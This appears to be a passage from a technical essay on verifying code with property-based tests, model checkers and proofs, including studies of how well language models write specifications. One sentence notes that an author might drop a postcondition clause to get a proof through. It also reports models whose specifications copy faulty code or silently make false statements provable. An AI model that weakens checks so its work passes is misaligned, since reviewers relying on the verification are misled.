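Language models can write property tests too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that reads Python code, infers properties from the code and its documentation, writes Hypothesis tests and reports the failures it classifies as bugs. The paper claims few false alarms, but someone still has to separate the good reports from the bad. According to Naziri and colleagues, the agent's developers reviewed 50 of its 984 reports, chosen from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to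 be real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues then tried the same agent on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the C compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's independent reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and the rest await a reply. On the two compilers, the researchers compared the agent with specialised *fuzzers*, programs that feed in strange inputs and look for crashes. One fuzzer found 23 crashes and another found 4, while the agent found 4 different ones. Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a tool looking only for crashes would miss. In 78% of the agent's tests, the program's documentation stated the property being tested, so a model can often take properties from the documentation instead of guessing them from the code.

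A property-based test is a sensible default for any function with a property that someone can write down, since it takes little more work than an ordinary test. It works badly when the relevant behaviour is hard to observe. Naziri and colleagues mention a scheduling program that had to exceed one of its limits before a test could show how it had read a line of its settings file.

### Bounded model checking and symbolic execution

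A *bounded model checker* covers all inputs, up to a fixed number of passes through each loop. It replaces each loop with that many copies of its body, turns the program into a logical formula that is true exactly when some check fails, and gives the formula to a solver. Any values the solver finds that make the formula true are an input that breaks the program. If no such values exist, the program passes for every input within the limit. The tool also checks that every loop finishes within the limit. If one doesn't, the result is inconclusive and the user has to raise the limit.

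The midpoint calculation has no loop, so bounded model checking covers it completely. The harness lets `low` and `high` be any non-negative 32-bit integers with `low` no larger than `high`. The solver then looks for a pair whose sum overflows, so nobody has to think of testing a list with a billion items.

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind that Amazon developed for Rust. Kani checks for overflow, division by zero and reads past the end of an array without any specification, and users can add their own conditions. It found eleven bugs in industrial Rust projects that testing and fuzzing had missed. In the Rust standard library, it runs more than 16,000 harnesses on every code change, so the method can be fast enough for everyday development.

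Loops can make model checking with Kani too slow to be practical. One of the paper's examples is a function from the software that runs Amazon's cloud functions, which computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With 64-bit inputs its loop can run at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every case, but the resulting formula was so large that Kani did not finish within an hour. When the researchers supplied a loop invariant, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds.

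The run that timed out was checking that the result divides both inputs. The fast run checked a weaker postcondition, that the result is greater than 0, because the solver could not derive the full property from the invariant by itself. Kani did prove the invariant, which implies the full property once the loop ends, but a program that calls the function can rely only on the postcondition.

Other accounts of the work on the Rust library describe similar limits. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025) also identifies loops as the main difficulty for Kani's bounded checks. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that its results do not cover termination, because Kani could not yet check it. A month later, Delmas and colleagues describe a new clause for checking termination.

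*Symbolic execution*, a related method, runs the program with symbols in place of numbers. At each `if`, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. A solver then works out whether any input can reach an error along a given path. Twenty independent `if` statements produce more than a million paths, so the method works best when the code has few branches or the paths can be merged.

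Both methods suit code that has short loops and either does arithmetic on fixed-size numbers or manages memory directly. The harness looks much like a unit test, so a team can begin without learning to write invariants.

### Deductive verification: a proof of `split`

Deductive verification, the method Dafny uses, removes the limit on loops. Verus applies it to Rust, SPARK to a version of Ada, and Frama-C to C.

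For the repaired `split`, the verifier starts by assuming that n ≥ 1 and total ≥ 0. The first line divides total by n, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r with

total = nq + r and 0 ≤ r < n

The second line builds r shares of q + 1 cents and n − r shares of q cents. The postcondition makes three claims about them:

- There are n shares, because r + (n − r) = n.
- The shares sum to total, by the same algebra as before: r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = total.
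- No two shares differ by more than one cent, because every share is either q or q + 1.

A solver usually proves such a claim by searching for a counterexample. It takes the known facts, adds the statement that the shares do *not* sum to total, and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. No such numbers exist for the repaired function, but the faulty one, whose shares sum to nq, has a counterexample when total is 1 and n is 2.

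The proof uses n ≥ 1 to rule out division by zero, but it never uses total ≥ 0. In Python, the remainder lies between 0 and n − 1 even when total is negative. In Java or Rust, dividing −7 by 3 normally leaves a remainder of −1. The algebra for the sum still works, but a program can't create −1 shares, so a translation into either language would need the precondition total ≥ 0.

### Why a loop needs an invariant

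Python's `*` operator builds a list of equal shares in one step. Many languages have no such operator, and a programmer would add the shares one at a time:

```python
def split(total, n):
    q, r = divmod(total, n)
    shares = []
    while len(shares) < n:
        shares.append(q + 1 if len(shares) < r else q)
    return shares
```

At the loop, the verifier replaces what it had established about the variables the loop changes with what the invariant states. Without an invariant, it can prove only that there are at least n shares after the loop, which leaves their sum unconstrained.

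If i is the number of shares so far, this invariant is enough:

i ≤ n, every share is q or q + 1, and the shares sum to iq + min(i, r)

where min(i, r) is the smaller of i and r. The verifier has to check it in three places. Before the loop, i is 0 and the empty list sums to 0. During a pass, if i is less than r, the loop adds q + 1 cents and the formula grows by the same amount. If i has reached r, the loop adds q cents, min(i, r) stays at r, and the two sides again agree. After the loop, i equals n. Since r is less than n, the sum is nq + r, which is total. For 1000 cents and 3 people, the running sum goes 0, 334, 667, 1000. To show that the loop stops, the verifier needs only the fact that n − i falls by one on each pass and never goes below 0.

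An invariant can be true but too weak to be useful. Suppose the programmer left out the part about the sum and stated only that i ≤ n and that every share is q or q + 1. The verifier could confirm this on every pass, but at the end of the loop this would prove only that there are n shares of q or q + 1 cents each, which is also true of the function that loses money.

The verifier treats calls to other functions in much the same way. It proves each function against its contract once, then uses the contract in place of the code wherever another function calls it. This allows a proof to cover a large program one function at a time, but it requires contracts throughout. Delmas and colleagues say that Verus and two similar tools for Rust need so much work of this kind that few people outside specialist teams use them. They were presenting a rival tool, but the complaint is common. Solver-based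 proofs can also break for little reason. Lean's developers recalled in a talk that with Z3, the solver behind Dafny, minor edits to a program often made its proof fail. Leonardo de Moura created both Z3 and Lean, so he knows the problem well, though he also has an interest in Lean's success.

### A proof attempt that found a bug

Writing an invariant for a verifier can expose a mistake in the programmer's reasoning. This happened with TimSort, the standard sorting method in Python, Java and Android. De Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to prove the Java version correct but couldn't, because it had a bug.

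TimSort divides a list into already sorted stretches, called runs, and records their lengths. Each length is supposed to be greater than the next two combined. Lengths that follow this rule grow so quickly that even a huge list has only a few runs, and the program set aside memory for the record on that basis. After adding a run, it merged runs until the last three lengths obeyed the rule, on the assumption that all the earlier ones still did.

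Suppose the recorded lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three now satisfy the rule, because 80 is greater than 45 + 30, so the merging stops. But the program doesn't go back to check the first three, which break the rule because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

When enough runs break the rule, the record outgrows the memory allocated to it and the program crashes. The researchers built inputs that caused this crash. In the Java version at that time, it took a list of about 67 million items, which explains why years of tests and daily use on billions of devices had not settled whether the program was safe. According to ERCIM News' *Java bug fixed with formal methods*, people had known of a bug since 2013 but had never fixed it properly. The researchers encountered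 it again while attempting the proof, and in February 2015 they supplied a fix that checks the last four lengths instead of three.

They then proved the repaired version with KeY, a Java verifier. The proof took more than two million steps, thousands of them by hand, which is a lot of work for one library. But finding the bug needed only a precise statement of the rule and an attempt to show that the code preserved it.

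Proof attempts don't always find a bug. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich used KeY to prove Java's other main sorting method correct. The only mistake they report was a loop invariant in the source code that did not always hold.

### Proof assistants

Some properties are too hard for an automatic solver to prove. For example, *differential privacy* is a way of publishing statistics with enough random noise that they reveal little about any one person. Amazon uses a program that generates this noise, and the talk by Lean's developers describes a proof that the noise has the right distribution. The proof is more than 12,000 lines long and uses Fourier analysis, which a solver could not be expected to work out. In a proof assistant, the author can build such a proof from a library of existing mathematics.

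This level of assurance has taken years of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of CompCert, a C compiler, at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, and the proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The same essay describes a coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, so the CompCert and seL4 figures may be a poor guide to the effort future proofs will take.

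A solver is enough for `split`, but a proof assistant is worth the effort when proving a property requires real mathematics, or when so much other software depends on the code that even the verifier itself should not be trusted without checking.

### Model checking of a design

A function can work correctly whenever it runs alone but fail when two copies run at the same time. In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) gives the example of a shop's inventory program that checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one. With one item left, two customers' requests can both pass the check before either subtracts, and the stock falls to −1.

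Each request has two steps, so the four steps can run in six orders. In four of them, both requests pass the check and the shop sells its last item twice. An ordinary test will rarely show this, because the gap between the two steps is so short that one request nearly always finishes before the other makes its check. Eisele's property-based test checked the arithmetic on a thousand stock levels, but the fault was in the order of the steps. He also wrote a test that makes the failure happen every time by holding both requests in the gap, but he had to know which order was dangerous before he could write it.

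To check a design in TLA+, a language for describing systems, an engineer states how the system starts, which steps it can take and what must always be true. A *model checker* called TLC then visits every state that the model can reach and, if the rule fails, prints the steps that led to the failure. De Gouw and de Boer mention that engineers at Amazon Web Services use the same approach.

Three requests of two steps each can run in up to 90 different orders, and five such requests in up to 113,400. TLC saves work by visiting each state only once, but engineers still have to keep the model small, with perhaps three customers and two items, and hope that a mistake in the design will show up at that size. TLC also checks only the model, and the Java code may differ from it.

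This check is worth doing before anyone writes the code, for any design in which messages can arrive late or several processes share data. A separate proof about each function would not have caught the inventory fault.

### The argument over proof

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Verification has been expensive in the past. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and each line needed about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. For most software, bugs cost less than the work of proving the code correct. Kleppmann adds that users often bear the cost of bugs instead of the developer.

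Kleppmann thinks language models make proofs easier to produce, because a model can keep trying while the proof checker rejects every invalid attempt. He also thinks they make proofs more necessary, because people can't carefully review all the code that models write. He would rather have the model prove its code correct than read the code himself. He accepts that writing the right specification then becomes the hard part, but says this is still much easier than writing a proof by hand.

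There is also a good case for putting testing first, because a proof needs a specification and a great deal of software has none apart from the code itself. Nobody can write a short postcondition for a pleasant page layout or a useful list of recommended films, and people often learn what they want from such a program only by using it.

Speed is also hard to verify by proof. A proof can bound the number of steps an algorithm takes, but the time in milliseconds depends on the processor, its memory caches and whatever else is running. A mathematical model of all that would be harder to build than the program. An engineer can instead time the code on the machine that will run it.

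Testing also gives quicker answers when the code is wrong. A failed proof attempt can leave it unclear whether the code is correct, as with the 316 programs that Amrollahi and colleagues could neither prove nor refute. A failing property-based test produces an input that anyone can check, so it makes sense to run one before spending hours trying to prove something false.

Bloch took a similar view after finding the fault in his binary search. He wrote that proving a program correct isn't enough and that "you have to test it too". A test on a large enough list would have exposed the assumption in Bentley's proof.

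Much of this disagreement comes from having different kinds of code in mind. Kleppmann's argument fits code whose requirements are short, exact and unlikely to change, such as encryption, compression, file formats, access rules and calculations with money. The case for testing first fits user interfaces, recommendations, early prototypes and anything judged by its speed. The choice is harder for ordinary business software, which has rules that someone could write down but hasn't. For that software, the choice depends on how often models can produce the proofs and at what price.

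### Which code deserves a proof

Comparing the length of the requirement with the length of the code is a good place to start. Lean's developers report that an AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That property fits in a few lines, while the code is long and intricate, so the proof replaces a lot of careful reading. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the property, so tests still have to measure how small the files become and how long the work takes.

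The harm a rare failure can do matters just as much. If a failure shows a customer the wrong picture, a failure rate below 0.1% may be fine. If outsiders can choose the inputs and gain from a mistake, as they can with a login check or a program that reads files from strangers, an average failure rate means very little and a proof is much more useful. The same is true when tests can't practically reach the dangerous inputs, as with TimSort.

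A proof is less attractive for code that changes every week, because each change may break the proof. It is also less attractive for a function that mostly calls databases and other companies' services. A proved core still has to exchange data with unproved parts, which Imperial College London's essay calls the boundary problem. The essay recommends using property-based tests broadly and proofs for selected parts. A team can move the important calculation into a small function that takes and returns plain values, and prove only that function.

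When production code is too complicated to prove correct, perhaps because it has to be very fast, a team can write a second version that is short and slow and prove that one correct. The team then runs both versions on large numbers of random inputs to see whether they ever disagree. Amazon's access-control language Cedar is checked this way. The production code is still only tested, but its results are compared with those of a proven version.

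`split` has a three-part postcondition, handles money, rarely changes and depends on nothing else, so it is a good candidate for a proof. Running the property-based test first would be reasonable, since it takes a minute and would catch the rounding fault. The web page that shows each person their share needs ordinary tests and someone to look at it.

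## Writing the postcondition

The postcondition for `split` looks obvious on the page, but a customer or manager would have asked for something more like "split the bill fairly". Turning such a request into a specification takes five steps:

1. List the inputs the function must accept.
2. Relate the result to the inputs.
3. State what must stay unchanged.
4. State what happens on errors.
5. State security properties separately, as rules for the whole program.

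### Splitting the bill fairly

The request doesn't cover the case of no people. An empty list of shares sums to 0, so if the total is 1000 cents and n is 0, no result satisfies the postcondition. The team has to exclude this case or choose an error to report. If the total is also 0, an empty list is a valid result, and the team might allow it.

The request doesn't mention refunds either. Suppose a programmer drops the condition that the total is not negative and uses the repaired Python function for refunds too. Three people pay a 1000-cent bill as 334, 333 and 333. When the restaurant refunds it, `split(-1000, 3)` returns −333, −333 and −334, because Python rounds −1000/3 down to −334 and the function then adds one cent to each of the first two shares. Both calls return three shares with the right sum, no more than one cent apart, but the first person has lost a cent and the third has gained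 one. The team could forbid negative totals and pay refunds from a record of what each person paid, or it could add a rule that `split(-total, n)` must return the shares of `split(total, n)` with their signs reversed.

Relating the result to the inputs requires deciding what "fairly" means. It could mean equal shares, or shares in proportion to what each person ordered. `split` can't calculate proportional shares because it never receives the orders, so this decision may change the function's inputs as well as its postcondition.

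When three people split 1000 cents as equally as possible, one of them has to pay an extra cent. The postcondition accepts all three possible lists, and it should stay that way if nobody cares which one the function returns. A team that cares can add a clause such as sᵢ ≥ sᵢ₊₁ for every i, which assigns any extra cents to the people at the front of the list and leaves exactly one right answer. A rule that people take turns paying the extra cent would need a record of past bills, so it can't be a postcondition of `split` as it stands.

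The third step matters little for `split`, which only returns a list, but it matters a lot for the function that then charges people's accounts. If that function's postcondition requires only that each diner's balance falls by that diner's share, a function that also empties a stranger's account would satisfy it. The postcondition also needs a *frame condition*, which here requires that every account not on the bill keeps the same balance. Verifiers have shorthand for frame conditions. In ACSL, the annotation language that Frama-C uses for C programs, `assigns \nothing` means that a function changes nothing outside itself.

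For errors there are two choices. If n ≥ 1 is a precondition, avoiding `split(1000, 0)` is the caller's job. This is reasonable when the same team writes and checks every caller. If the number comes from a web form, nobody has promised that it is at least 1, so either the code that reads the form must check it or `split` must handle it. Suppose the team gives `split` that job, forbids negative totals and lets anyone pay the extra cent. The specification is then:

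- If n ≥ 1 and total ≥ 0, return n shares with s₁ + … + sₙ = total and |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ 1 for every i and j.
- Otherwise, raise an error and return no shares.
- In both cases, change nothing else.

A security property has to hold for every sequence of actions an attacker might take, so it can fail even when every function meets its own postcondition. In the refund example, someone who arranges to be third on the list gains a cent each time the restaurant charges and refunds that bill, and a program could repeat this all day. Requiring that a bill followed by its full refund leave every balance unchanged would rule this out.

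Such properties are often short. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from blockchain software: any transaction that the network accepts must be able to pay at least its processing fees when it runs. The design has a complicated exception that sometimes lets an account spend money it would normally hold in reserve. A reviewer can judge the property without understanding this exception, because the property doesn't mention it.

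### Requiring less than the code does

A good postcondition usually leaves the programmer some freedom. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, illustrate this with a function that takes a whole number x and may return any whole number y greater than x. They scored several specifications on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with x + 1 and x + 2 as right results and x and x − 1 as wrong ones:

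| Precondition | Postcondition | Right results accepted | Wrong results rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always true | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Always true | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Always false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Someone who wrote the postcondition after reading code that returns x + 1 would probably write y = x + 1. That code is correct and would pass, but a later version that returns x + 2 would fail, even though it would pass a postcondition that followed the requirement. The fault in the bottom row of the table is in the precondition, which excludes every input, so even a perfect postcondition guarantees nothing.

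A postcondition copied from the code also can't check that code independently, as with the one that expects 999 cents. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the code happens to be right. The task defines a series of shapes made of square cells. The first is a single cell, and each later shape adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. A correct program computes the number of cells in the nth shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1.

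When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. Frama-C proved this at once because the code uses the same formula, and it would also have done so if both had contained the same mistake. The model's precondition allowed n from 0 to 32,768, the range in which the result fits into a 32-bit integer, although the task has no shape number 0.

When GPT-5.5 saw the requirement too, it wrote a definition: the first shape has 1 cell, and the nth has 4(n − 1) more than the one before. Frama-C's solvers could not prove that the code matches this, because the proof needs induction. The missing step is short. If the formula holds for n − 1, then

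2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1

A person would still have to check that each shape adds 4(n − 1) cells, but the definition comes from the problem. A team that kept whichever specification passed would have discarded that definition.

The same pattern appeared across the study's 500 correct programs. The three models' specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, 18.5% when they were also given the requirement, and 9.3% when they were given the requirement and only the function's header. Part of the drop occurs because a model can't write loop invariants without the loop's code. But a team that chooses a tool by its pass rate will still tend to choose one that copies the code.

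When the requirement is itself a formula, such as a tax rate set by law, the postcondition and the code may look the same. That is fine if whoever wrote the postcondition took it from the law.

### How much it helps to know the rule

A *logic bug* is a fault that makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) describes one in the database SQLite. After a change to the code that speeds up queries, SQLite evaluated `0 OR 2` as 2 instead of 1, its value for true. A test that only checked whether the query ran would have passed.

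Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a study in which Anthropic measured how much a written rule helps a model find logic bugs. For each of 21 known bugs in an image library, two compression programs and SQLite, the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix. In the blind trials, the model had to read the code and work out which rule it might be breaking. In the informed trials, the researchers also told the model the rule.

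The researchers compared four methods, giving the model three runs at each bug with each method and up to 1,000 inputs per run. The model succeeded if any input made the faulty and repaired versions give different results. In one method, which the researchers called informal correctness proofs, the model reasons about whether the code is correct without a machine checking the argument.

| Method | Bugs found, rule not given | Bugs found, rule given |
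|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 | 2 |

In the informed symbolic execution trials, the model also found 13 bugs just by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

The jump from 8 to 21 exaggerates what a team would gain by writing its rules down. The researchers gave the model the rule that the code was known to break, which also told it where to look. A team with a new program doesn't know which of its rules the code breaks, if any, so it would have to give the model a long list of rules that mostly hold. A more realistic experiment would include the broken rule in such a list. Even so, the model found every bug in the same code once it knew what the code was supposed to do, so its main difficulty in the blind trials was probably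 working that out. The researchers also say that forming a hypothesis from source code alone remains a challenge.

Newer models find more of the bugs in blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 disclosed by the end of 2024. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found 1, and Mythos 5.2 found 5, so memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

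### How well models write specifications

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested how well 24 models could write complete preconditions and postconditions for 40 small tasks. The models saw a description and a few examples but no code, and wrote each condition as a Python function that returns true or false. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the researchers' own condition on every test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 78% of its attempts correct, while the best open models reached 47%. The paper also cites a 2024 study, nl2postcond, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat failed to write a correct postcondition for about 39% of the programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old too, and current models would probably do better.

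Some mistakes came from the wording of the tasks. One task asked for the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter, and no model got it right in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 came close, but they counted "11" as a stutter although 1 is not a letter. Another task asked for code to replace spaces with a dash, and some of Claude's answers failed a single test because they treated a vertical tab as a space. Prasetya and colleagues concede that this task's description was arguably ambiguous. A stronger model might read the stutter task more carefully, but it would still have to guess whether a vertical tab counts as a space.

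The models in that benchmark had no code to copy from. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three newer models both the requirement and a program that might be wrong, which is closer to what happens when a team checks AI-written code. Of their 1,403 C programs, all from programming contests, 903 were faulty. A *faithful* specification accepts what the requirement allows and rejects everything else, so verification against it should fail on every faulty program.

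| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |

With GPT-5.5, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a pass was some evidence that the code was correct. With GPT-5.4-mini, a correct program was only 1.6 times as likely to pass. Faulty programs passed 185 times in total. In 111 cases the specification reproduced the code's fault, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. Reproduced faults made up a larger share with GPT-5.5, accounting for 27 of its 33 false passes.

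These figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited the verifier to 30 seconds. A correct program also failed if the model made a syntax error or chose a poor loop invariant, even if the postcondition was good. The researchers judged faithfulness by running tests, but the results agreed only moderately with human reviewers' judgments and left a third of GPT-5.5's attempts on faulty programs unclassified.

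The study's comparison with HoarePrompt counts more directly against formal specifications. HoarePrompt needs no verifier. Instead, a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program, then judges whether the program is correct. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. For a quick opinion on whether code matches a requirement, this is far more useful than a method that accepts only a quarter of correct programs.

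The researchers also had the models work out the conditions from the requirement before seeing the code. This made almost no difference on faulty programs, where faithful specifications rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Several rounds of feedback from the verifier raised the number to 799, though GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with feedback than without. The models could still change their conditions after seeing the code, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a person fixed the conditions first.

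*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of model-written specifications that a verifier had accepted. It collected 13,716 attempts by five mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, to write contracts and proofs for small Rust functions. The Verus verifier accepted about half. The study then compared the accepted contracts with reference contracts, ran them on test cases and checked whether they were vacuous. Only 42.3% of them passed all three checks.

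Many of the other 57.7% failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to the reference, which doesn't show that they differ from it. About 24% of the accepted contracts had firmer evidence against them, usually a test case that the contract got wrong. One function had to return a shortest list from a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection, so given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

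On average, the accepted contracts failed to accept 9% of the right results and failed to reject 4% of the wrong ones. They also failed to exclude 23% of the inputs that the reference ruled out. Allowing these extra inputs may do little harm, because Verus has proved the code for them too, though only against the model's own postcondition. A higher acceptance rate did not reliably mean better contracts. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's work than of Llama's, but the two models' contracts were about equally likely to match the reference.

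There is little evidence on the newest models. Nair and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 tasks in Lean with four set-ups. Lean accepted between 69% and 96% of the attempts as well formed, depending on the set-up and the task collection, but a well-formed condition can still express the wrong rule. On the 189 tasks with usable tests, 185 of 756 attempts passed. Most of the rest failed because of errors in the testing software, so the results don't show how often the specifications were wrong.

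Reference specifications can contain mistakes too, even when experts write them. In one of Nair and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly required a triangle with base 2 and height 3 to have an area of 3. The benchmark's reference would accept an area of 999, because its conditions apply only when the base is 0. Wang, Jiang and colleagues identified 61 suspicious reference contracts among their 762 tasks and marked 36 of them as probably defective.

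### What a model may draft and what a person must decide

A person has to make the decisions that the request leaves open, because skill with code won't reveal the answers. For `split`, the person has to decide what "fairly" means, who pays the extra cent, how refunds work and what to do when there are no people. They should also decide the security properties and what counts as an error. A model can help by listing the open questions before anyone writes code.

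Once the answers are in writing, a model can draft the precondition and postcondition, preferably in a session without access to the code. After a person approves them, the model can read the code and write the loop invariants, but it should not change the approved conditions. Invariants are much safer to delegate than postconditions because a wrong invariant makes the proof fail, while a wrong postcondition can let incorrect code pass.

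A model can also work from rules people have already written in another form. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude turn existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into formal specifications. The specifications covered whether the code could crash under stated conditions, so Claude didn't have to guess what the libraries were for. The resulting guarantees don't extend to other kinds of fault.

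A reviewer should be able to trace each clause in a draft to a sentence in the requirement or to a recorded decision. A clause with no such source may have come from the code or may settle a question that nobody has answered yet. Missing clauses are harder to notice, as in the contract that accepted [9], so the team should also test the draft on correct and incorrect results before relying on it.

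## Testing the specification before relying on it

A verifier will accept correct code even when the specification is useless. Suppose we cut the postcondition for `split` to its first clause, which requires only that the function return n shares. The repaired function still verifies, because it does. It also verifies if we remove the postcondition entirely, since there is then nothing to prove about its result. In both cases, the verifier reports the same success as it did for the full postcondition.

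A *weak specification* accepts some wrong results, as the single clause about n shares does. A *vacuous specification* excludes nothing, because it is always true or applies to no possible input. Either kind can go unnoticed while the code is correct. But if a model later rewrites `split` and loses the remainder again, for example, the verifier will still report success, whether the author left out the necessary clause by accident or to get the proof through.

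### Verified programs with no postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how little a verifier's acceptance can mean in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). They reproduced Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's 2025 pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns the verified program into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, ten times per exercise. The smallest set, HumanEval, has 164.

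| Exercises | Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with no postcondition | Accepted programs that refer to a separate specification | All programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 94.7% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 90.4% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 89.4% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

Most of the HumanEval programs were probably correct, since they passed the tests. But for 94.7% of the programs Dafny accepted, it had proved nothing about the result. It had shown only basic properties, such as that the program terminates and doesn't read past the end of an array. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92.2% of the programs, but little more than half passed the tests.

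The 1.9% figure counts programs whose postcondition refers to a rule defined in a separate specification file, which is how Vempaty and colleagues organise their own pipeline. They caution that a missing reference does not prove a specification empty. Another 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition without such a reference, and a postcondition like `r == 2 * x` can be good without one. A rule in a separate file can also be always true, and so check nothing. The 94.7% figure is more reliable because those programs had no postcondition at all.

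The original pipeline was also not designed to produce such postconditions. Its example prompt contains a function without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected results that Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the single percentage that people use to summarise such a pipeline rather than the pipeline itself. They tested only one model, which may have copied the example's structure.

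A team can look for weak and vacuous specifications by asking five questions, in this order:

1. Can any input meet the precondition?
2. Does the postcondition accept known right results?
3. Does it reject known wrong results?
4. Does the proof fail when someone breaks the code on purpose?
5. Can a person read the specification back as the requirement?

### Preconditions that no input can meet

Suppose the team first writes `split` for bills, with the precondition total ≥ 0. Later someone adds total < 0 for refunds and forgets to remove the old condition. The precondition is now

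n ≥ 1 and total ≥ 0 and total < 0

No number is both negative and not negative, so no call can meet this precondition. Any code will now verify, including the repaired `split` and a function that always returns an empty list. A counterexample would have to satisfy the precondition, so the solver finds none and the verifier reports success.

A precondition isn't contradictory if at least one concrete input, such as total = 1000 and n = 3, satisfies it. An engineer can also put `assert false` on the first line of the function and run Dafny. If Dafny proves the assertion, the precondition is contradictory. If the proof fails, that is weaker evidence than a concrete input, because a solver sometimes misses a contradiction.

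A contradiction can also hide in the type of a variable. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took correct steps of mathematical reasoning, changed each into a wrong one, and had models translate both versions into Lean. One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The wrong version had 51 in place of 45. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, made x a real number in the correct version. In the wrong version it made x a natural number, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write out:

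```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers. No natural number x gives 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The assumption `h` is therefore impossible, like the precondition for bills and refunds, so a false claim can be proved from it.

When a model translates a wrong statement into a provable one, Cornish and colleagues call it *silent correction*. Across 12,784 pairs of steps, all four models trained specially for translation did this often. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, did it most on the three harder sets of problems. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. These results are for mathematical statements, not software contracts, but the same thing can happen in code. For example, if a Rust translation of `split` declares `total` as an unsigned number, which cannot be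 negative, it rules out refunds even though nobody wrote `total ≥ 0`.

A precondition can also allow some inputs but exclude others that the function must handle. If the precondition for `split` required n to divide total exactly, a total of 900 with n = 3 would satisfy it, and the faulty version that rounds every share down would verify. The team should therefore test the precondition with every kind of input that the requirement mentions. For `split`, these might be a total of 1000 with n = 3, 1 cent between 2 people, a total of 0, and a single person. The team should also test inputs that the precondition ought to exclude, such as n = 0.

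Designs have a similar problem. Tolmach and Klaus count theorems as useless if they are about invariants that hold because the interesting state never occurs. In a model of the shop's inventory program, the rule that stock never falls below zero would hold if a mistake stopped customers from buying anything. An engineer can check for this by using the model checker to search for a state in which the shop has sold its last item.

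### Right and wrong results for `split(1000, 3)`

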